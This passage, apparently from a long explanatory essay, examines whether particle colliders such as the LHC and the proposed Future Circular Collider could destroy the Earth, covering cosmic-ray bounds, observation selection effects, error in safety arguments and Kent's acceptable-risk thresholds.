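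Another kind of search helps with that case. If gravity is strong at short distances, some collisions should lose energy to gravitons, the carriers of gravity, which escape into the extra dimensions. Physicists can look for that loss without assuming anything about black holes. A. V. Sokolov and M. S. Pshirkov, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, cite LHC results that put M_D, the energy at which gravity becomes strong, above 3.5 TeV. Giddings and Mangano assumed that making a black hole takes at least three times that energy, or 10.5 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov require five times, or 17.5 TeV, which is more than the LHC can supply.

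### What a safe record is worth

RHIC ran for 25 years without causing a disaster, but that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 11 per cent a year. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, RHIC would still have had a 78 per cent chance of running that long safely. At one in 1,000 a year, the chance would have been 97.5 per cent.

A collider's own record lacks the margin that natural collisions can provide, because the next year's collisions are a sizeable fraction of all those it has already made. The LHC's upgrade makes this worse. According to Sokolov and Pshirkov, it aims to increase luminosity, which sets the collision rate, sevenfold, so a single year of running could produce as many collisions as several earlier years.

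Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. If spacetime has six dimensions, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume it, so an intact Earth today is no evidence that the LHC didn't make one in 2012.

### The machine CERN wants next

On 22 May 2026 CERN's governing Council backed the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as its preferred next project, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*. The FCC's ring would be 91 kilometres around, compared with 27 for the LHC, and the Council expects to make a final decision in 2028. The plan is to build two machines in the same tunnel, one after the other. According to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*, the LHC will retire in 2041, and the first FCC machine would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons,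 at up to 0.365 TeV from about 2045 to 2070. A proton collider with a collision energy of 100 TeV would follow.

The electron machine would operate far below the LHC's energy. A cosmic-ray proton needs only about 7×10^13 eV to reach a collision energy of 0.365 TeV, and such protons are plentiful. The proton machine is a long way off. NewsNowGR's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)* reports that nobody can yet accelerate protons to the energy it requires. CERN has not secured the money for the first stage either. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) described difficult negotiations ahead over a cost of about 16 billion euros, and Feresin's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) also reported that the funding was unsettled.

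### How often nature reaches 100 TeV

A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5×10^18 eV to produce a 100 TeV collision with a proton at rest, about 50 times the energy needed to match the LHC. At these energies, the number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as the square of that energy. The Earth has therefore received about 2,600 times fewer cosmic rays that can match a 100 TeV collider than can match the LHC, or around 10^19 since it formed. Sokolov and Pshirkov assume that such a collider would collect 10,000 inverse femtobarns over its life, which is about 10^18 collisions.

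So the Earth has experienced the equivalent of only about ten complete runs of this machine, compared with 100,000 for the LHC. Even without the speed objection, the Earth's survival would only limit the risk per run to about one in ten.

The argument about vacuum decay still holds, because it relies on collisions throughout our past light cone. Strumia's method gave well over 10^40 such collisions at the LHC's energy. Reducing that by the same factor of 2,600 leaves more than 10^36, which is at least 10^18 times as many as the collider would make.

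The cautious bound on strangelets, drawn from the rate of supernovae, would be too weak to give much reassurance about the next machine. It had already weakened to about one in a thousand for the LHC. If the new machine also collided lead nuclei, at seven times the LHC's energy, the same trend would weaken the bound by another factor of about 500, to one in two. But the physical reasons to doubt that strangelets form get stronger with energy, because the density of baryons falls. The safety case would therefore depend more on theory than it did for the LHC.

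### What the cosmic rays are made of

These counts for 100 TeV protons all assume that cosmic rays are protons. If some are heavier nuclei, the counts would fall by more than the LHC's count would, because the required energies are close to the highest that cosmic rays reach.

| Cosmic ray | Energy needed for 100 TeV per pair of nucleons | Collision energy per pair if the cosmic ray has 10^20 eV |
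|---|---|---|
| Proton | 5×10^18 eV | 430 TeV |
| Helium (4 nucleons) | 2×10^19 eV | 220 TeV |
| Nitrogen (14 nucleons) | 7×10^19 eV | 120 TeV |
| Iron (56 nucleons) | 3×10^20 eV | 58 TeV |

If the most energetic cosmic rays were all iron, their collisions would almost never match those in a 100 TeV collider. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano treated a predominance of heavy nuclei as a worst case, "contrary to mounting experimental evidence". Later evidence, however, suggests that the most energetic cosmic rays are not mostly protons.

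The evidence on which nuclei make up cosmic rays comes mainly from the Pierre Auger Observatory, which covers 3,000 square kilometres of Argentina. A cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere starts a cascade of particles, and the observatory's telescopes record the faint ultraviolet light it produces. A heavy nucleus behaves like a bundle of nucleons that share its energy, so its cascade tends to peak higher in the atmosphere and vary less than a proton's. Cascades vary too much to identify the nucleus behind any single one, but the distribution over many events reveals the mixture.

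In *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026), the Auger collaboration analysed 58,453 cascades recorded over 17 years. Above about 2.5×10^18 eV, the average mass of the cosmic rays rises with energy and the mixture of nuclei becomes less diverse. The collaboration calls this strong evidence against the old assumption that protons dominate. Mayotte (2025), in *Measurement and Interpretation of UHECR Mass Composition at the Pierre Auger Observatory*, had already described the combined results as "effectively ruling out proton dominance". The change begins at about half the energy a proton needs to match the new collider, so it affects all the energies relevant to the comparison.

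The measurements become sparse near the top of that range. *Lightest and heaviest nuclei as keys to the origin* (2026) uses Auger composition data that reach only about 6×10^19 eV. Converting the depth of a cascade into a mass also requires a model of collisions at energies no accelerator has reached, and the collaboration says the resulting uncertainties are hard to quantify.

### Stable black holes at 100 TeV

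Sokolov and Pshirkov extended Giddings and Mangano's LHC safety analysis to a 100 TeV collider. They assumed that black holes do not evaporate through Hawking radiation, although they consider this radiation an inevitable consequence of quantum theory. As in the LHC analysis, black holes would grow too slowly to be dangerous in seven or more dimensions, and in five they would be dangerous only if the theory were finely tuned. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore concentrated on six.

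They estimated how many black holes the collider would make and how many would be slow enough to stay in the Earth. At most about 70 per cent of a collision's energy would go into the black hole, which must weigh at least five times M_D, so the collider could make none if M_D were 14 TeV or more. For the second estimate, they allowed for the spread in the black holes' masses and sideways motion. The simpler method used for the LHC would have missed between 30 and 50 per cent of the trapped black holes. They then calculated how many black holes cosmic rays would have left in a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses over a billion years.

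If the black holes keep their electric charge, the white dwarf stops all of them. It would have collected more than 66,000 if cosmic rays were all protons, and a single one would destroy it within 40,000 years. White dwarfs that old exist, which rules out charged stable black holes. This conclusion holds if only about one in 67,000 cosmic rays with energies between 5×10^18 and 5×10^19 eV is a proton, so Auger's evidence against a proton majority does not undermine it.

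For neutral black holes, the survival of white dwarfs excludes only values of M_D below 7.3 TeV. Even if every cosmic ray were a proton, the limit would be only 7.4 TeV. The star's ability to stop black holes limits the argument. As M_D rises, black holes get smaller and hit fewer particles, and the amount of matter needed to stop one grows almost as the cube of M_D. By Sokolov and Pshirkov's formula, stopping the lightest black hole at an M_D of 14 TeV would take about five times as much matter as lies along the star's diameter.

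Magnetic fields shield neutron stars from cosmic rays, so Sokolov and Pshirkov considered neutral black holes that form elsewhere in space and later hit a neutron star. Their argument excludes values of M_D only up to 4.1 TeV if a tenth of cosmic rays are protons, and up to 5.4 TeV if all are.

This leaves a gap for neutral, stable black holes in six dimensions with M_D between 7.3 and 14 TeV. By the paper's growth formulas, one of these would take at least two and a half million years to consume the Earth. The gap is wider if Plaga was right to worry about objects lighter than the standard threshold. If a black hole could weigh as little as M_D, the collider could make them for values of M_D up to 70 TeV. By the same stopping formula, if it still applies, they would all pass through the white dwarf once M_D exceeded about 11 TeV. As with the lightest black holes at the LHC, the argument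 that these are safe depends on the theoretical reasons to expect that they would decay.

New observations could narrow the gap before anyone builds the proton machine. The LHC's searches for escaping gravitons can raise the lower limit on M_D. Sokolov and Pshirkov expect a robust limit from neutrinos striking neutron stars, once astronomers measure a flux of neutrinos with energies above 10^5 TeV. An old neutron star in the dense gas near the centre of the Milky Way would also help, because cosmic rays striking that gas would have been making black holes around the star throughout its life. When Sokolov and Pshirkov wrote, the oldest neutron star known there was at most about 100,000 years old.

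## How far can a safety argument from past survival be trusted?

The bounds on strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay all rely on the survival of something, whether the Earth, the Moon, a white dwarf or the space around us. If a natural collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it, so people might find no sign of a past disaster even if one had been very likely. The bounds also depend on long calculations, and a mistake in a calculation can be far more likely than the disaster that the calculation seems to rule out.

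### The record every survivor finds

Suppose cosmic rays are so dangerous that a planet like ours has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, which means about one fatal collision per planet every 650 million years. Out of a million such planets, about 1,000 would be left today. If people evolved on some of them and studied their planet's past, they would find billions of years of cosmic rays and no disaster. If cosmic rays were harmless, all million planets would survive, and people on them would find the same thing. A physicist who cited the planet's record to show that a collider is safe would therefore make the same argument in either case, and would falsely reassure people if cosmic rays were dangerous.

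The argument from past survival is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some disasters leave nobody to observe them. This problem entered the collider debate in earnest with *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), an extended version of a note in *Nature* by the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argued that the Earth's long survival does not seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years and we have been lucky.

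### Whose ruin would we have seen?

The bias goes away if the evidence comes from an object whose destruction people on Earth would have survived to see. In the dangerous universe of the example, if each of the other seven planets faced the same odds as the Earth, the probability that all seven would still be intact is only 10^-21, yet they are. A planet that had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter would have kept its mass, so astronomers would have noticed its gravity even if they could not see it.

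Tegmark and Bostrom recognized that the survival of the other planets would not be evidence of safety if their destruction would have destroyed the Earth too, for instance by throwing out particles that started the same process here. They therefore added evidence from further away. Astronomers have seen planets around other stars block some of the starlight as they pass in front, which a collapsed planet could not do, and have found many stars more than 10 billion years old.

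The supernova and white-dwarf bounds largely avoid the bias for the same reason. If a strangelet or a black hole consumed a star many light years away, it would not harm us, and astronomers would see an explosion or find fewer old stars than they do.

The Moon is a harder case because it is so close. If strange matter were more tightly bound than ordinary matter by 10 MeV per nucleon, turning the whole Moon into it would release about 7×10^37 joules. The Earth would intercept about 5×10^33 joules, some 20 times the energy needed to overcome its own gravity and break it apart. Even if neutrinos carried 99 per cent of that energy harmlessly through the Earth, the rest would be enough to boil the oceans thousands of times over. If the conversion took a billion years, the Earth could still receive nearly as much heat from the Moon as from the Sun. Although the Moon's destruction would be visible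 from Earth, we might not have survived it. The Brookhaven panel's upper limits on the risk, which are based on the Moon's survival, are therefore less free of the bias than they look. They avoid it only if the conversion releases much less energy or takes much longer.

The survival of other objects gives us no independent evidence against vacuum decay, because light from a bubble would reach us only just before its wall did. Hut and Rees's argument therefore depends entirely on our own survival, so Tegmark and Bostrom needed a different kind of evidence to repair it.

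### The date at which the Earth formed

They took that evidence from the Earth's age. If something sterilises each region of space on average once every τ years, a region stays intact for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The later a planet forms, the longer its region must stay intact for people to appear there. So if sterilisation is common, most observers should live on planets that formed early.

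The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed at 5 billion years would be about 60 times as likely as one like the Earth to reach any given age. If τ were 10 billion years, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. The Earth's late formation would therefore be more surprising in a more dangerous universe.

To turn this into a limit, Tegmark and Bostrom started with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, taken from simulations that included the build-up of heavy elements and the effects of supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They multiplied the estimate by e^(−t/τ) and calculated how often an observer would find that their planet had formed as late as the Earth or later. This happens less than 5 per cent of the time if τ is below 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1 per cent if it is below 1.1 billion. The result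 doesn't depend on how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve, which nobody knows, because a longer wait reduces every planet's chances by the same factor.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes sterilise a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. The limit would be stricter for vacuum decay if bubbles can start anywhere in our past light cone, because the spacetime volume from which a bubble could have reached us grows as the fourth power of time.

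The argument's weak point is the estimate of when habitable planets formed. Tegmark and Bostrom thought its assumptions could shift their result by about 20 per cent. But if early planets were unsuitable for life for a reason the simulations left out, the Earth's late formation would be normal no matter how dangerous the universe was.

### From a natural rate to a collider's risk

Tegmark and Bostrom then used the Brookhaven review's judgement that natural events would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times more often than accelerators would. They divided a rate of one catastrophe per billion years by 1,000 to get an upper limit of 10^-12 on the annual risk from accelerators.

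That step depends on which natural collisions are equivalent to the collider's, the same problem that weakened the earlier bounds. For vacuum decay, the ceiling is far higher than necessary. Well over 10^40 collisions at the LHC's energy have occurred in our past light cone, an average of roughly 10^30 a year, compared with about 10^16 a year in one of the LHC's detectors. Applying the billion-year limit to those numbers puts the risk from a year of LHC collisions below about 10^-23.

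For a disaster that has to start inside the Earth, the relevant comparison is with the cosmic rays that hit the Earth. They make about 8×10^12 collisions a year at the LHC's energy, and the LHC makes over 1,000 times as many. The same reasoning then allows an annual risk of about one in a million, before accounting for the speed objection. The figure of 10^-12, published three years before the LHC started, does not apply to it. For black holes, the case for the LHC's safety still depends on evidence from white dwarfs and on theory.

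### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The title is their term for the range of disasters that we could not find in our own past.

In their simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it does. In 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50 of the 500 that do. The survivors therefore live in 550 histories, and only 1 in 11 of those contains an eruption. If they take that frequency as the chance of an eruption, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

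As the chance of surviving falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They called Hut and Rees's argument partly misleading for this reason. The bias matters most for hazards that scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. It need not apply where there is other information, as with passing stars, whose danger astronomers can estimate by counting the stars nearby.

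In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the figure of 5.5 but not what people infer from it. He points out that the figure describes what survivors will probably see if the true chance of an eruption is one in two. Survivors instead need to know what the true chance probably is, given what they have seen.

A record of 100 periods with nine eruptions, all of which people survived, is about 10^17 times more likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. The ratio would be the same for nine heads in 100 coin tosses, because the chance of surviving nine eruptions is the same for both eruption rates and cancels out. But if we take survival as given and ask only how many eruptions survivors would see, the record favours 1 in 2 by about 200,000 to one. The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own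 survival as evidence.

Thomas argues that people on Earth may count their own survival as evidence about volcanoes. He imagines a Martian who was never in danger from Earth's volcanoes and who learns the Earth's history. For the Martian, the long survival of people on Earth is plainly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth can know everything the Martian knows, and Thomas sees no reason why simply being one person rather than the other should affect anyone's estimate of the risk. The person on Earth could not have found a fatal eruption in the past, but what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have.

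Thomas grants that survivors can mislead. A researcher who seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that they reached 100. A researcher who chose the same people when they were young, and saw them all reach 100, would learn a lot. The Martian is like the second researcher, because the Earth was next door all along. The case of the Earth's own inhabitants is less clear. Nobody chose the Earth because it had survived, but its inhabitants could ask the question only because it had. Thomas expects his treatment of this case to be controversial, because theories of how to reason about one's own place among observers conflict. Still, anyone who holds that survival is no evidence has to explain why two people with the same facts about volcanoes should disagree about them.

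For colliders, the disagreement has little practical effect. Thomas recalculated the limit on vacuum decay by treating the universe's age of 13.7 billion years as ordinary evidence. The table compares the results, with the last two rows of the right-hand column calculated with the same formula.

| Confidence | Shortest average time between sterilisations, from the Earth's formation date | The same, if survival counts as ordinary evidence |
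|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | about 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | about 3 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | about 2 billion years |

The limits differ by less than a factor of two, a small difference compared with the 14 powers of ten between natural collisions and the LHC's. Other estimates of the shadow are larger but still modest. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the shadow is real and finds that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. He worries more that a disaster might be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. That would matter for a collider only if its collisions did something that natural ones do not.

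### When the calculation may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of less than 10^-40 at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford, although his paper with Giddings had given no probability. A physicist cannot be that sure of any result that took dozens of steps to calculate.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), which is

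P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

An illustration, with invented numbers, shows what the second term does. Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^-15. Suppose also that the argument has a 10^-3 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 10^-6. Then

P(X) ≈ 10^-15 + 10^-6 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-9.

The total risk is a million times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Lowering that figure from 10^-15 to 10^-40 would hardly change the total. The physicists could reduce it only by making a flaw less likely or by showing that a flaw would be less dangerous.

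The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. If the reported risk is 10 per cent, a small chance of error barely changes the estimate. The correction nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because a probability that small cannot fall much further.

### How often careful work contains a mistake

There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used error rates in other fields as a rough guide. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for mistakes that someone notices and considers serious. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong,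 mostly because of rounding and copying errors. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dose error.

None of these figures is about theoretical physics, and Ord and colleagues allowed that the hard sciences may be more reliable. But the Brookhaven panel, Dar and colleagues, and Kent all made mistakes about the strangelet bounds in careful published work on whether the Earth could be destroyed. None of these mistakes meant that a disaster was likely, so the chance that a safety argument contains an error is higher than the chance that it contains one that matters.

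Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can go wrong. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory, such as Newton's law of gravity. The astronomer also needs a model, which includes the positions and masses of the asteroid and the Earth and a decision about which other bodies to ignore. Finally, someone has to do the calculation. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

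P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

It helps to separate errors of theory, model and calculation because their remedies differ. A second physicist can find an arithmetic mistake by repeating the calculation. Repeating it would not have corrected Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because his theory left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside and which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, had the right theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

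For strangelets, the arithmetic is a smaller concern than the reasoning behind it. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times larger than the argument's upper limit on the annual risk, 2×10^-9. Some of the steps are modelling choices, such as how fast a strangelet can hit a nucleus without breaking, and nobody can check these against a sample.

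They also treat the neglect of the selection effect as a flaw in the RHIC safety case that went unnoticed for five years while the collider ran. If Thomas is right, neglecting it was not much of a mistake. So experts can disagree about whether a feature of an argument is a flaw, as well as about how likely the argument is to be flawed.

### Do several arguments multiply the safety?

One reply is that nobody relied on a single argument. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree in principle, and give the example of the three arguments about black holes at the LHC, which are based on decay, electric charge and white dwarfs.

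Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the arguments fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that all three arguments share. The chance that they all fail is then about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the product. Adding a fourth or fifth argument that depends on the same assumption would not lower that chance.

The arguments about strangelets do share assumptions. Kent warned that the bounds from nature rely on some of the same theory as the theoretical case, and the bounds also share assumptions with each other. The Brookhaven panel's formula for survival on the Moon assumes that a strangelet is equally likely to break up at any collision energy, and Dar and colleagues assume that a strangelet holds together about as firmly as an ordinary nucleus. If strangelets are more fragile than that, fewer of the natural ones would survive to do damage,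 and both bounds would weaken, while the slow strangelets at RHIC might be just as dangerous. If, as Kent argued, a bound deserves no more confidence than its assumptions, then trusting a ceiling of 2×10^-8 requires near-certainty about a kind of matter that nobody has seen.

Dependence between arguments can also help. If something stopped black holes at the LHC from emitting Hawking radiation, it would probably also stop them from losing their charge. The argument from charge is therefore most likely to hold when Hawking radiation fails, which is when it is needed. This is better than if the two arguments were independent. So besides counting the arguments, someone has to check, for each way one could fail, whether the others would still hold.

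Physicists can also share a mistake, since those who expect an experiment to be safe may check a reassuring result less carefully than an alarming one. Kent had heard that analysts of large disasters often assign one team to argue for safety and another to challenge that argument, and he wrote his 2000 paper to help with the second task. Ord and colleagues also recommend using two such teams, along with independent recalculation, and think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

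### If the argument fails, is disaster still unlikely?

The other reply is that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is low. Even if someone found an error in the LHC's safety case, the Earth would still very probably be safe.

Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, that is, the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the 6.5 billion people it would kill. That probability would then have to be below 1.5×10^-7. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

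For black holes, there is a substantive argument that a disaster would be unlikely even if physicists had made a mistake about how white dwarfs stop them. A disaster would still require strong gravity at short distances, five or six dimensions, and black holes that were both stable and neutral. A flaw in the white-dwarf argument makes none of these conditions more likely, and the chance that all of them hold is surely far below 0.15 per cent. Many flaws would also be harmless, like those in the collider papers, which lowers the average risk given a flaw.

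But this defence relies on theoretical arguments that the case already used. If "the argument" means only the white-dwarf calculation, theory can show that its failure would not be dangerous. If the theory is part of the argument that fails, no physical reasoning is left to show that the remaining risk is small. The reply that disaster would still be unlikely therefore repeats the reply about multiple arguments, and it has the same weakness, because the remaining arguments may share the mistake.

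It is reasonable to judge the remaining risk tiny because most mistakes in physics have nothing to do with destroying planets, but that judgement can't be very precise. If the chance of a flaw is 10^-3, the risk given a flaw would have to be 10^-12 to keep the total at 10^-15. That is a lot of confidence to place in a guess about what happens when the physics one relied on is wrong.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would, absurdly, also rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can show that doing so won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Strangelets and black holes are different because physicists had described in detail how they might consume the Earth.

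They also applied the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that people should accept a reported risk of 10^-9 as it stands, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 10^-6. The combined estimate is about 10^-7, 100 times the reported risk. But the formula doesn't show whether 10^-6 was the right figure to use. In the earlier illustration, a physicist who put the risk given a flaw at 10^-9 instead of 10^-6 would get a total of about 10^-12, and no experiment could settle which figure was right.

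## How small must a risk of destroying the Earth be?

Even if the chance that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth were certainly no higher than 1 in 50 million, someone would still have to decide whether that was low enough. Dar and colleagues, who published this upper limit, called it "safe and stringent". Glashow and Wilson, in a 1999 commentary, and Brookhaven's director also treated it as reassuring. None of them compared it with the risks that governments allow from other hazards. Kent did, and concluded that the limit was far too high.

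### From a probability to a number of deaths

Kent treated each upper bound as if it were the true risk and multiplied it by the number of people the disaster would kill, about six billion at the time, to get the expected deaths. The table applies this calculation to the published upper bounds on the strangelet risk.

| Ceiling on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Evidence behind it | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
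|---|---|---|
| 2×10^-11 | Moon's survival, most favourable assumptions | 0.12 |
| 2×10^-8 | Rate of supernovae | 120 |
| 2×10^-6 | Moon's survival, or supernovae if strangelets act very slowly | 12,000 |
| 10^-5 | Moon's survival, weakest revised figure | 60,000 |

The first version of the Brookhaven review put a ceiling of 10^-4 on the risk. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) equates a risk of that size with more than 700,000 certain deaths in a world of over seven billion people.

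The word "expected" is misleading, because by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Kent compared the risk of 2×10^-8 to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, but he gave two reasons, both standard in risk analysis, for taking the 120 expected deaths seriously.

1. People are usually risk averse. They prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer makes a profit. A gamble is therefore at least as bad as its average cost.
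2. Each additional death is at least as bad as the one before. If C(n) is the cost to society of n deaths, then C grows at least in proportion to n, and for any probability p

p × C(N) ≥ C(p × N).

Together these imply that a 2×10^-8 chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent was sure the government would not have approved RHIC if, for example, a radiation hazard were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths. He thought the risk would be negligible only if the expected deaths were well below one, which requires a probability well below 1.6×10^-10. Only the most favourable lunar ceiling is lower than that, and not by much.

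Kent multiplied the supernova bound by the world's population to test whether the bound was reassuring by itself, and the multiplication is legitimate for that purpose. The result, 120, is a ceiling on expected deaths, and Kent agreed that the true number may be zero. *New Scientist* quoted Alvaro De Rújula, a co-author of the bound who led a CERN panel on the question, as calling the multiplication "absurd". He was right if he meant that 120 is not a forecast.

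Kent's thought experiment is easier to question. Many people think knowingly killing 120 people is worse than exposing everyone to a tiny risk with the same average toll. Governments approve roads and tunnels even though engineers can predict that some people will die building or using them. So people might reject the deadly version of RHIC partly for reasons that don't apply to the real one. On the other hand, risk aversion makes the real risk worse than its average toll suggests, because a society can recover from losing 120 people but not from the destruction of the Earth.

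### The comparison with nuclear waste

Kent looked for a published standard and chose the British rules for burying solid radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site to stay below 10^-5, and told operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10^-6. It set a separate limit of 10^-6 a year for rare natural events that could expose people to dangerous doses. These limits protect the people most at risk from a site, usually a few to a few hundred people. Such events would typically kill fewer than ten.

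Kent read this as a rule against running a risk greater than 10^-6 a year of killing about five people, which is 5×10^-6 expected deaths a year. Dividing by six billion gives the probability of killing everyone that has the same expected deaths:

5×10^-6 / 6×10^9 ≈ 10^-15 a year.

Risk aversion would make the limit stricter. The supernova ceiling, at 2×10^-9 a year, is about two million times higher than this limit. A similar calculation for the United States gives an even lower limit. Johnson reports that American regulators often act when a private company's product or pollution has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Dividing that chance by seven billion people gives about 10^-16.

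Kent's calculation treats the waste rules as a limit on the total number of expected deaths, but they can also be read as a limit on the risk to each person. The rules allow someone living near a waste site to face a risk of 10^-6 a year, and a catastrophe with a probability of 10^-15 a year exposes each of us to a billionth of that. If everyone on Earth faced the permitted risk, about 6,000 people would die every year. Kent's reading fits the limit on rare natural events best, because an earthquake at a waste site could harm the whole group at once. It is harder to justify for the other limits, so British policy can defensibly be read as setting a limit of 10^-15 a year, but it doesn't require that reading.

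### Counting people who have not been born

Destroying the Earth would also prevent every later generation from existing. Kent made a deliberately crude estimate of how many people that would be. If about 10^10 people live on the Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the total is

10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives.

This is roughly ten million times the present population, so it lowers the acceptable risk from 10^-15 to about 10^-22 a year. Kent saw no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one who will live in the future. He also pointed out that the British rules protect people in the distant future at least as much as people alive now.

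The rules only partly support him. They protect people who will exist from harm, which is different from counting it as a loss if people never exist. Kent acknowledged that it is hard to say who bears such a loss. As a test, he suggested asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is almost the same, so anyone who answers yes is placing a high value on future lives, while anyone who answers no need not require a risk below 10^-15. Kent believed policy should rest on the majority view, but he thought people had not debated the question enough for anyone to know what that view was.

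The upper bound on the probability of vacuum decay at RHIC, about 6×10^-25 for ten years of gold collisions, meets even the stricter limit. None of the upper bounds on strangelet risk based on natural evidence comes close to meeting that limit.

### Benefits and overcaution

Kent's critics objected that he had considered the risk but not the benefits of the experiment, so his limits were bound to be too strict. He thought this was partly fair. His question about 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, since people who know what RHIC offers would still refuse to accept those deaths. He also pointed out that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible. But he conceded that 10^-15 might be too strict, because RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could be greater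 than 10^-15.

This concession is a bigger problem for the limit of 10^-22. If extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, preventing extinction from another cause would save about as many. A 10^-15 yearly chance that RHIC's results would eventually help prevent such an extinction would therefore balance a 10^-15 yearly chance that RHIC destroys the Earth, which is ten million times higher than the limit allows. Nobody can estimate either chance, so when the number of lives is this large, the verdict depends on comparing two guesses. Kent's limit leaves out the chance that RHIC helps prevent extinction.

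Others told Kent that such limits were Utopian and would end scientific progress. He answered that a limit of 10^-6 was already in use for waste, and that he would reconsider if someone identified specific activities that the stricter limits would wrongly stop. He accepted that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. He thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk at RHIC a great deal.

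But lowering the bounds on the risk can't solve the whole problem, because no study could rule out a flaw in the argument behind a bound with the confidence that a limit of 10^-15 requires. Applied strictly, Kent's limit would therefore stop any experiment for which someone had worked out in detail how it might cause a disaster, even if nearly every expert thought that impossible.

A third objection was that people take up risky pleasures rather than organise their lives around survival, so perhaps humanity should be equally relaxed about very small dangers. Kent thought this was arguable, but said public policy counts lives because the value of life seems to be more widely shared and more strongly held than most other values. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare colliders with the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, which raises a separate moral question.

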